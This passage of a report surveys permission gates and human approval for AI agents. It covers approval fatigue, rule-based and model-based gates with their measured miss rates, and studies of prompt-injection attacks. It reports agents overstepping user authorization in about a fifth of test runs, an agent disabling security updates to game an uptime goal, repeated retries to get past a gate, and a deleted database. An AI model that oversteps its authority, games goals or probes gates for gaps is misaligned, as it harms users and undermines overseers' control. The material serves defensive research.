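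The study shows that people will approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones and a mistake has no consequences for them. It cannot show how much better they would do if mistakes had real consequences. The lack of consequences is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Anthropic's records of real use offer a partial check. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working database. These users had something at stake, but flagged sessions are not typical, so the figure cannot give the overall rate at which users approve harmful actions.

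### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet done damage.

In 105 of the reports, problems with user review contributed to what went wrong. In 80, users had let the agent run without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A few reports involved both problems. People rarely report a prompt that worked, so the reports help show how review fails, but not how often it fails.

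A typical approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in `setup.py` to run. A command that builds a program may also run a script from a third-party component, and that script could copy the user's login keys. The user could not discover this by reading the prompt more carefully.

Programmers' habit of reviewing code does not seem to carry over to commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily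 be due to chance.

Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy use might explain the difference, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

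These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible. The survey also did not cover which actions users had approved in advance. Still, the lack of a link between the two kinds of review is plausible. Reviewers can study a code change for as long as they need, whereas a prompt to approve a command interrupts other work and requires them to predict what the command will do.

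### Standing approvals

Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by telling an agent's software not to ask again. Depending on how the option is worded, that one decision can cover far more than the user has just considered. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have let Codex use the command on other files later without asking.

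Standing approvals are common in Claude Code. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It also found that 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can.

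It is unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of users with rules. Nearly half of all users had approved almost anything in advance if the figures cover all users, and about a quarter had if they cover only users with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks.

These rules have the weakness that Wijesekera and colleagues measured on phones, and an agent's circumstances probably vary more than an app's. A rule that lets an agent delete files without asking may be harmless in a folder of test results but disastrous in a folder of family photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click also adds to what the agent may do, and the systems they examined had no systematic way to narrow those permissions again.

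Some designers want software to learn users' preferences from their past answers to permission requests, which works only if those answers express preferences. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A program that turned a user's last 20 approvals into a rule might keep approving requests that the user had accepted only out of fatigue.

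A standing approval can also exceed the authority of the person who gives it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If several developers work on the same system, the most permissive one may in effect decide what agents can do to it. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams set permissions together. Claude Code's automatic mode lets an organization add rules that users cannot waive by asking the agent. Such rules restrict the agent more than the user, who may still be able to run a forbidden command by hand.

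### Rules that users write in advance

If people decide badly in the middle of a task, they might decide better beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the tasks called for.

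One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight actions, leaving the group to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

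The rule-writers blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the first group and 54 percent in the second. The adjusted difference from the first group was 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32). The difference from the second group was less certain. Participants reported a similar sense of control in all three groups.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked, and 15 because of an "allow" rule. The table shows how often people approved each action when they saw a prompt.

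| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model passed on some | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
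| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan's experiment cannot show why the rule-writers approved more. They saw prompts only where their own rules were set to "ask", so they faced a different set of decisions from the other participants. More than half of the rule-writers also joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar when these late joiners were excluded.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler is entitled to accept insurance that they did not ask for. A better test is whether people's approvals matched their own earlier wishes. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer saw a prompt for an overreach action after having answered "never" for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

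No task required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule in that category would have blocked only overreach. But participants did not know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

### When people do look closely

Yan's first group is also evidence that approval has some value. They approved 94 percent of the required actions but only 40 percent of the overreaching ones. People who clicked without reading would have approved both at about the same rate. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Those conditions are very different from judging shell commands all afternoon. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake, so low stakes alone do not make people approve everything.

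Claude Code users also reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users who reject more than a third of plans are evidently reading many of them. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. None of these studies compared the two kinds of approval directly by showing some people a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a command prompt. Plans also leave out details, so the commands that follow may do things the user never considered.

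People say they check riskier requests more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These self-reports may overstate their care, since 48 percent said they read requests carefully in general. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line displays of changes to a file, less often approved four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands. These developers may be more careful people, or they may be used to having something concrete to check.

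Reducing the number of prompts is probably not enough. Yan's first group saw 18 prompts, 7 of which concerned overreach. The second group saw only 10, because the model had removed most of the harmless requests, but 7 still concerned overreach. The second group approved 46 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the first, whereas people in the alarm experiment described earlier responded to more alarms when more of them were true. An 11-minute session may have been too short for the second group to learn that most prompts deserved a refusal, and nothing bad happened when they got one wrong.

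Zhong and colleagues propose moving many decisions to the end of the task, when the user can see what the agent has done. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked reasonable to the agent but had not yet been applied to the real files, so the user could still reject them.

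This makes changes easier to understand, but does less to ensure that anyone pays attention to them. A list showing that a build command has altered the user's login settings is much more informative than the command itself, but somebody still has to read the list. The approach also works only for changes that the system can hold back. If an agent has read a password and sent it elsewhere, discarding its changes to files does not help, so YoloFS requires the user's permission before an agent can access sensitive files.

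Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human approval because users know things that appear nowhere in their instructions, such as how much risk they will accept. This argument is stronger for some questions than for others. For example, the owner of a folder may be the only person who knows whether anyone still needs the photographs in it, but is often a poor judge of whether `python3 setup.py` will delete them.

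## Permission gates for AI agents: how they decide and how well they work

A program can answer some questions about a tool call without a person, such as by checking the record every time to see whether an airline ticket allows changes. Such programs follow the design of the *reference monitor*, which James Anderson described in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor stands between programs and the files or devices they use. As described earlier, it must check every access and resist tampering. It must also be small enough for people to verify.

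In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a principle they called *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the user who is refused complains, whereas in a system that allows access by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed because the access succeeds.

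An agent's gate can take the form of a function with four inputs:

g(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

The model's call supplies the tool and the arguments. The state is the information the gate has about the world at that moment, the policy is the set of rules, and "ask" refers the call to a person. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a system for running agents built around separating the model's request from the host program's decision, though it claims no formal guarantee of safety. Most of the difficulty lies in the state, which may be wrong or incomplete, and the policy, which may not mean what its author intended.

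### One booking change

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a gate that uses a language model to draft rules in advance from a company's written policy. The gate then checks each call in about 3 microseconds without using a model. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or return goods.

Four rules guard the tool that changes flights:

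- It must not run if the ticket is basic economy.
- It must not change the cabin if the passenger has already flown part of the trip.
- It must not charge a payment method that is missing from the passenger's profile.
- It must not run until the passenger has confirmed the change.

Suppose a passenger asks to fly a day later. The call would go through the gate like this:

1. The agent looks up the reservation and the profile. From the results, the gate records that the ticket is ordinary economy, that no flight has departed, and that the profile contains a certain credit card.
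2. The agent requests the change and charges it to that card. The first three rules have no objection, but the passenger has not confirmed. The gate refuses and returns the rule, along with the policy sentence behind it.
3. The agent lists the details, and the passenger answers "yes". The gate records a confirmation.
4. The agent repeats the request. The gate allows it, and the call uses up the confirmation.

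The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the passenger has approved, the state does not change. This protects the measurement premise against one source of error, since the agent cannot supply the fact that permits its own action. The gate still relies on the tools, so a wrong entry in the airline's database would give it a false fact.

The rules treat missing facts differently. The basic economy rule is a prohibition, which blocks a call only while its condition is known to hold, so the call passes if the agent skips the lookup and the gate has no record of the cabin. The confirmation rule is a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is known to hold, so a missing fact stops the call. Only the precondition follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, so NOMOS prefers preconditions for policy sentences about confirmation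 and authorization.

Letting each confirmation cover only one call, even if that call fails, also protects the customer. In one recorded run, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human colleague. This was inconvenient, but an agent that repairs a failed call may also change what the customer agreed to, and a confirmation that stayed valid would cover the altered call too.

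### Fewer violations, and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues counted violations using separate rules they wrote by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for a shop. Counting with the gate's own rules would have been circular. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
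| Of these, violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, but nearly all of the drop came from violations. The agent made 119 permitted changes without the gate and 113 with it.

The gain in completed airline tasks is less certain, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 18. There is better evidence that consistency improved. The chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed rose from 23 to 37 percent, and the interval for that gain is 2.6 to 25.4 points. Blocking a forbidden change can keep a task from failing, because the benchmark checks the final database and the change would have made it incorrect. In retail, the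 small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

The airline tasks also favor a gate because in many of them the correct outcome is to change nothing. When Yu and colleagues used a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate raised completion from 22.8 percent to 46.8 percent (117 of 250 runs). The agent made only 28 changes across those 250 runs, so at least 89 of the 117 successes involved no change. An airline whose customers mostly make permitted requests might see a smaller benefit.

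The violation rate of 66.3 percent without the gate depends on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues required a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rate without the gate falls to 36.8 percent for the airline and 13.6 percent for retail. The gate reduces these rates to 2.6 and 5.3 percent, so it still prevents most violations under this reading.

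The gate and the hand-written rules also shared a mistake that was harder to see. Both blocked every use of the flight-changing tool on basic economy tickets, although the airline's policy lets these passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights. The checker therefore counted some wrong refusals as correct. Yu and colleagues found the problem only after they had another language model review a sample of refusals. It affected only 10 of the 234 violations, but it is a common-cause failure, like a flaw shared by identical sensors.

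Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 occurred because NOMOS had never turned two parts of the policy into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself.

False blocks can be far more common in other kinds of work. Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for the four parts of AgentDojo, the test set used in the study of races between tool calls. These policies mostly let the agent act only on recipients, links or files that the user had named. On tasks with no attack, the completion rate fell from 75 to 70 percent in travel, from 79 to 71 percent in banking, from 88 to 65 percent in office work, and from 90 to 14 percent in the messaging service Slack.

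Slack tasks often require the agent to act on something it has just read, such as a link in a colleague's message. The gate cannot distinguish that link from one an attacker planted, because the user named neither. It stopped every attack on Slack, where 70 percent had succeeded without it, but the agent failed six tasks in seven.

### Rules that block themselves

NOMOS's language model read each policy five times and proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for retail. The system then removed duplicates, defective rules and rules without majority support, which left 10 for the airline and 5 for retail. The defective rules named real tools but could not have worked properly.

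| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on an argument the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation by looking up an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication had succeeded, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the first step, which is the deadlock that Dijkstra described for guarded commands.

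A program can find this defect without interpreting the policy. The repaired rule guards the same tools as before, except any that can satisfy its condition. If the system has no tool that can satisfy the condition, the program rejects the rule. It rejected a rule requiring authentication at the airline because the airline's system had no tool for it.

Without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules could not have worked, nor could 3 of 5 retail rules in a separate test. The checks were still needed with a stronger model. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model draft the airline rules for about a dollar, and one of those rules would have blocked all 14 tools.

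The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. If rule A guards the tool that satisfies rule B, and rule B guards the tool that satisfies rule A, both rules pass the checks but neither tool can ever run.

The checks also cannot detect a rule that runs without error but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy said to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule on recordings of an agent working without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replaying can expose a rule that refuses too much, but it does not reveal that a rule is missing.

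### When the same command is safe once and unsafe later

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. As with the machine-speed command and the light curtain, the text of the command is not enough to determine whether it is safe. The gate also needs information about what happened between the two uploads.

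*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives each file a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and the label follows the data. Copying the inventory into the report makes the report sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. The rule still works if the agent passes the inventory through ten temporary files.

Tether finds out what a command like `python3 setup.py` does by running it on a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files.

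The translation is cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second. A search through every folder can therefore count as reading a secret file even if the agent never sees its contents, and later actions are then refused.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. One is that an agent that starts a permitted run without secret data never receives any, however long the run is. The proofs cover the simplified actions, so they apply to a real command only if Tether translated it correctly. They also don't cover harm that breaks no data-flow rule, such as a malicious change to code in a file the agent may edit.

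In tests on two sets of recorded coding and administration tasks, Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 percent). These figures exclude runs with background processes, databases or other things Tether does not model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of runs in one set and 22 percent in the other would need a judgment about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. They refined the policy by trying it on runs from the benchmarks, so it might block harmless runs more often on new tasks.

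Tether's rules stay the same from task to task, apart from lists of the files and hosts each task involves. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, generate a new policy for every request. A language model writes it from the user's words and the tools' documentation before the agent reads any outside data. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy might read:

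list transactions → send money, if the recipient and amount match a payment received last week

A plain list of permitted tools would have to include "send money", which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien can also write a policy in stages. For "do the tasks on my to-do list", it first permits only reading the list, then writes the rest of the policy once the list is available.

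Tiffany and colleagues tested this by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87 percent for lists of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks, they ruled out 65 percent of 212 attacks, compared with 32 percent for the lists. These figures are estimates rather than proofs because, for some attacks, the researchers relied on a model's search for a successful sequence or on their judgment.

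More than 80 percent of the attacks that remained possible depended on content. A policy can ensure that the agent sends one summary to Alice, but it cannot reliably check whether the summary is true. Policies are also weak when requests are vague, because a request like "handle my inbox" gives the policy's author little basis for restrictions.

Agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. Some failures occurred because the policy's author had guessed wrongly about unseen data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Writing and checking policies also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

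### Proving the decision correct

A gate's program can contain errors even if its rules are right. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote both the rules and the program that applies them in Lean, and proved that the program never allows a call that the rules forbid. It allows a call only if all of these hold:

- At least one permission covers the call.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
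- No prohibition applies.
- The program evaluated every relevant rule without an error.

The first condition makes refusal the default. The last covers missing facts, which would let a call get past one of NOMOS's prohibitions. LeanGuard treats an absent or malformed value as an error, and any error makes it refuse the call.

LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments and the state of the data at the time. A passenger's "yes" to a £50 change would not cover a £90 one, and it would lapse if the relevant record changed. LeanGuard records a permitted call before running it, so an agent that gets no reply cannot repeat a payment that may already have gone through.

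On τ²-bench, five small and medium-sized models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. The zero count is weaker evidence than NOMOS's figures, because Sankar and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the gate enforced. A separate language model, judging against the full written policy, flagged 9.7 percent of runs without the gate and 6.5 percent with it. Some of the flags with the gate were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements outside the formal rules or confirmations that the system had recorded incorrectly.

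Task completion also depended on how LeanGuard refused a call. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the gate and 68.9 percent when it only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate without the gate.

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Many legitimate tasks were impossible because the session had permission to read data but not to change it. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. Much of the loss elsewhere therefore came from the permissions, not from the proved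 program.

The proof does not show that the rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected, match the company's policy. It also assumes that the gate receives true facts, that every important call passes through it, and that it correctly recognizes a customer's "yes" in ordinary conversation. Of the five premises, the proof covers the decision logic, but measurement, completeness and coverage must be established in other ways.

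### Limits above the task

A language model that writes a new policy for each task may write one that is too permissive. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that limits the effect of this error with three layers of restrictions. An administrator writes a *root policy* for all tasks, a language model writes a *task ceiling* from the user's request, and a *task policy* sets what the agent may do at a given moment.

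In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to handle a caterer's invoice that a manager forwarded. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file, and the ceiling narrows this to one payment. The task policy initially allows no payments. After the agent looks up the vendor in the company's records, the task policy permits a single payment to the account listed there, regardless of any account number in the email.

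The user can approve a call that exceeds the ceiling, but not one that exceeds the root policy. Each approval covers one call. This limits the damage from careless approval, but the security model still relies on the user's answers. That is a large assumption, since the professional testers approved many planted commands.

Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the agent's plan. The planning model never reads the email. It can send a second model questions with a fixed set of answers, and the system counts the information in each answer against a budget. If the budget is 10 bits, enough for ten yes-or-no answers, an attacker who controls the email can choose among at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) courses of action.

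A computer has checked the proofs of this bound and of the rule that every call must satisfy the root policy. Neither proof shows that all 1,024 courses are harmless. A misleading email could still cause a payment of up to $5,000 to the wrong one of the three vendors. The proofs also assume that the administrator's root policy is sound and that tools accurately report details such as an email's sender.

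*Trident* reports completion rates of 54 to 74 percent under attack in tests with four models on 45 tasks written for the purpose. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls the system referred to them.

### A language model as the judge

Rules work best when a program can look up the facts they need, but whether "clean up old branches" allows an agent to delete versions of the code on a shared server depends on what the user meant. The automatic check from the tester study uses a language model to answer such questions, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains.

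Tools that only read data skip this check. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands that the user has not allowed by a narrow rule, go through two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage gives the model the same information and has it reason before deciding.

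Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its own request. NOMOS also leaves out the agent's claims. Unlike NOMOS, Anthropic's judge leaves out tool results too, because they may contain hostile text, so the judge may be unable to tell whether the agent found the job it wants to cancel in a search or made it up.

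| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, among 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The gate blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but can also release dangerous actions. It released about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, but also roughly 11 percent of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. That 11 percent is close to the rate in the earlier worked example, in which a strict gate's reviewer mistakenly releases one dangerous request in ten.

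If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a false block rate of 0.4 percent still means that about 83 percent of blocked actions are harmless, compared with 99 percent after the first stage alone. Anthropic reduces the disruption from false blocks by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The check missed about 9 of 52 overreaching actions, so the 17 percent miss rate is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases when tuning the first stage.

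In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misread the user's consent. It found words that resembled approval and did not check whether they covered that particular action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

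Rules can lead to the same mistakes about consent. In one of NOMOS's travel tests, the gate allowed a calendar entry that the user had never requested. Its rule required only that the user had requested some change, and the user's request to send an email met that condition.

Yu and colleagues built a model-based judge for the airline tasks and compared it with the rules. The agent completed about the same share of tasks with the judge (47.2 percent) as with the rules (47.6 percent). The judge made 347 model calls over 250 runs and raised the average time per run from 21 to 37 seconds. When they replaced the judge with a smaller model that could run on a company's own computers, the agent completed 16 percent of tasks on all five attempts, half the rate with the rules.

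Anthropic's check had different error rates in later tests. In the tester study, it missed 11 percent of planted commands. Sistla and colleagues tested the check with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the runs they had used for Tether. It caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and blocked something in 9.7 percent of the harmless ones.

The 9.7 percent counts whole runs, so it does not mean that the check had become worse than in March. If each action has an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false block, a run with 25 checked actions has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. The sample also contained only runs that Tether could model, which excludes many of the cases where a judge of meaning is most useful.

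Sistla and colleagues then gave the judge Tether's written policy. It blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5 percent) but also caught slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2 percent), because it applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently. With or without the policy, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Sistla and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a model classifying actions whose meaning matters and fixed rules deciding what happens next. Any guarantee would then hold only if the model had classified the action correctly.

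## What differs when an AI agent is the one being gated

An AI agent that is blocked from an action will often look for another way to do it, whereas a pump stopped by an interlock stays off. In May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, or find a loophole that satisfies the goal's wording but defeats its purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts.

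People do this too, as the operator with the air hose did at Formosa Plastics. In this respect, a gate for an agent is more like a gate for staff than one for equipment.

The reliability figures for industrial gates assume that dangerous requests arrive without regard to the gate's weak points. Suppose a gate wrongly allows 1 percent of dangerous requests. A machine that makes one such request has a 1 percent chance of getting through. If an agent answers each refusal with a different version of the request, and the gate judges each version independently, its chance of success within ten tries is:

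1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

A limit of three tries, like the one in Claude Code's automatic check, reduces this to about 3 percent. But the gate's errors may not be independent. If it blocks the first version of a request, it may block all ten, and an agent that finds a gap once may be able to use it every time.

It is also harder to block every route to an unsafe action when an AI agent is being gated, because an agent can try many routes, while a pump wired to a single starter can use only one. If there are 20 ways to produce the same effect, and the designers have an independent 99 percent chance of having closed each one, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one is open.

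But trying again is often the right response. The airline agent that NOMOS refused was right to get the passenger's confirmation and then retry. Designers therefore have to allow new attempts that meet the condition while stopping those that try to get around it. Telling the agent which rule it broke helps it comply, but may also help it find a way around the rule.

### Limits in ordinary language

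A boiler's controller compares the airflow with a number, but an agent's user may say only "fix this code" and leave most of the limits unstated. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this unavoidable, since users delegate tasks without defining exactly how the agent should carry them out. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. That share is not a failure rate, because people choose what to post about. In a separate study of 73 experienced users, the failures participants rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. A loose gate that relies on users to spot and repair damage may therefore work worst when the damage is most severe.

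Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents stay within what their users authorized in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Their test set, AuthorizationBench, began with 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorized. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account exceeds that instruction, even if it also finds the right fix.

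They expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 percent, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its limits.

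| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorized action | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Action causes direct harm or does not | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Planted malicious text or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent consulted its user first or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

The test deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, because blocking them would have hidden what the agent would otherwise have done. An agent can be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. The 19.2 percent figure is an estimate of how often a gate would have had something to stop, and it does not measure how often a gated agent causes harm.

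It also does not mean that one in five everyday tasks goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues built their test tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, and each task put some pressure on the agent to do so again. But they counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so they could have missed others.

More reasoning did not reduce overstepping overall, which suggests that the agents' problem was not too little thought about the request. The harness sometimes mattered more: GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 percent of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9 percent in the third. Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when they faced malicious text, which is a warning to designers who think of a gate mainly as a defense against attackers.

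Consultation is associated with less overstepping but may not cause it. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see, and they would be less likely to overstep in those tasks anyway. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues still found that the odds of overstepping were 40 percent lower after a consultation, but these factors do not capture how clear each limit was. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate of overstepping only from 19.2 to 14.0 percent.

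The simulated user was also ideal because it always replied and was scripted to refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed. The professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown would have been much less helpful in its place.

### Tools with no fixed list of effects

The designer of a valve's interlock can list every command the valve accepts, but nobody can list every command an agent might run in a shell, because the agent can write a new program and then run it. This adds to the qualification problem, which is that a designer can't list every condition for even a single action. A designer who blocks the shell commands known to be dangerous will therefore always miss some.

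Credentials cause the same problem. A *token* is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it usually works for whoever holds it. A gate on one tool gives no protection if the agent can use a powerful token through another tool. In the two incidents below, an agent deleted a company's data through an interface that had no gate, although its written instructions should have prevented the deletion.

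### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database, which according to SaaStr held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

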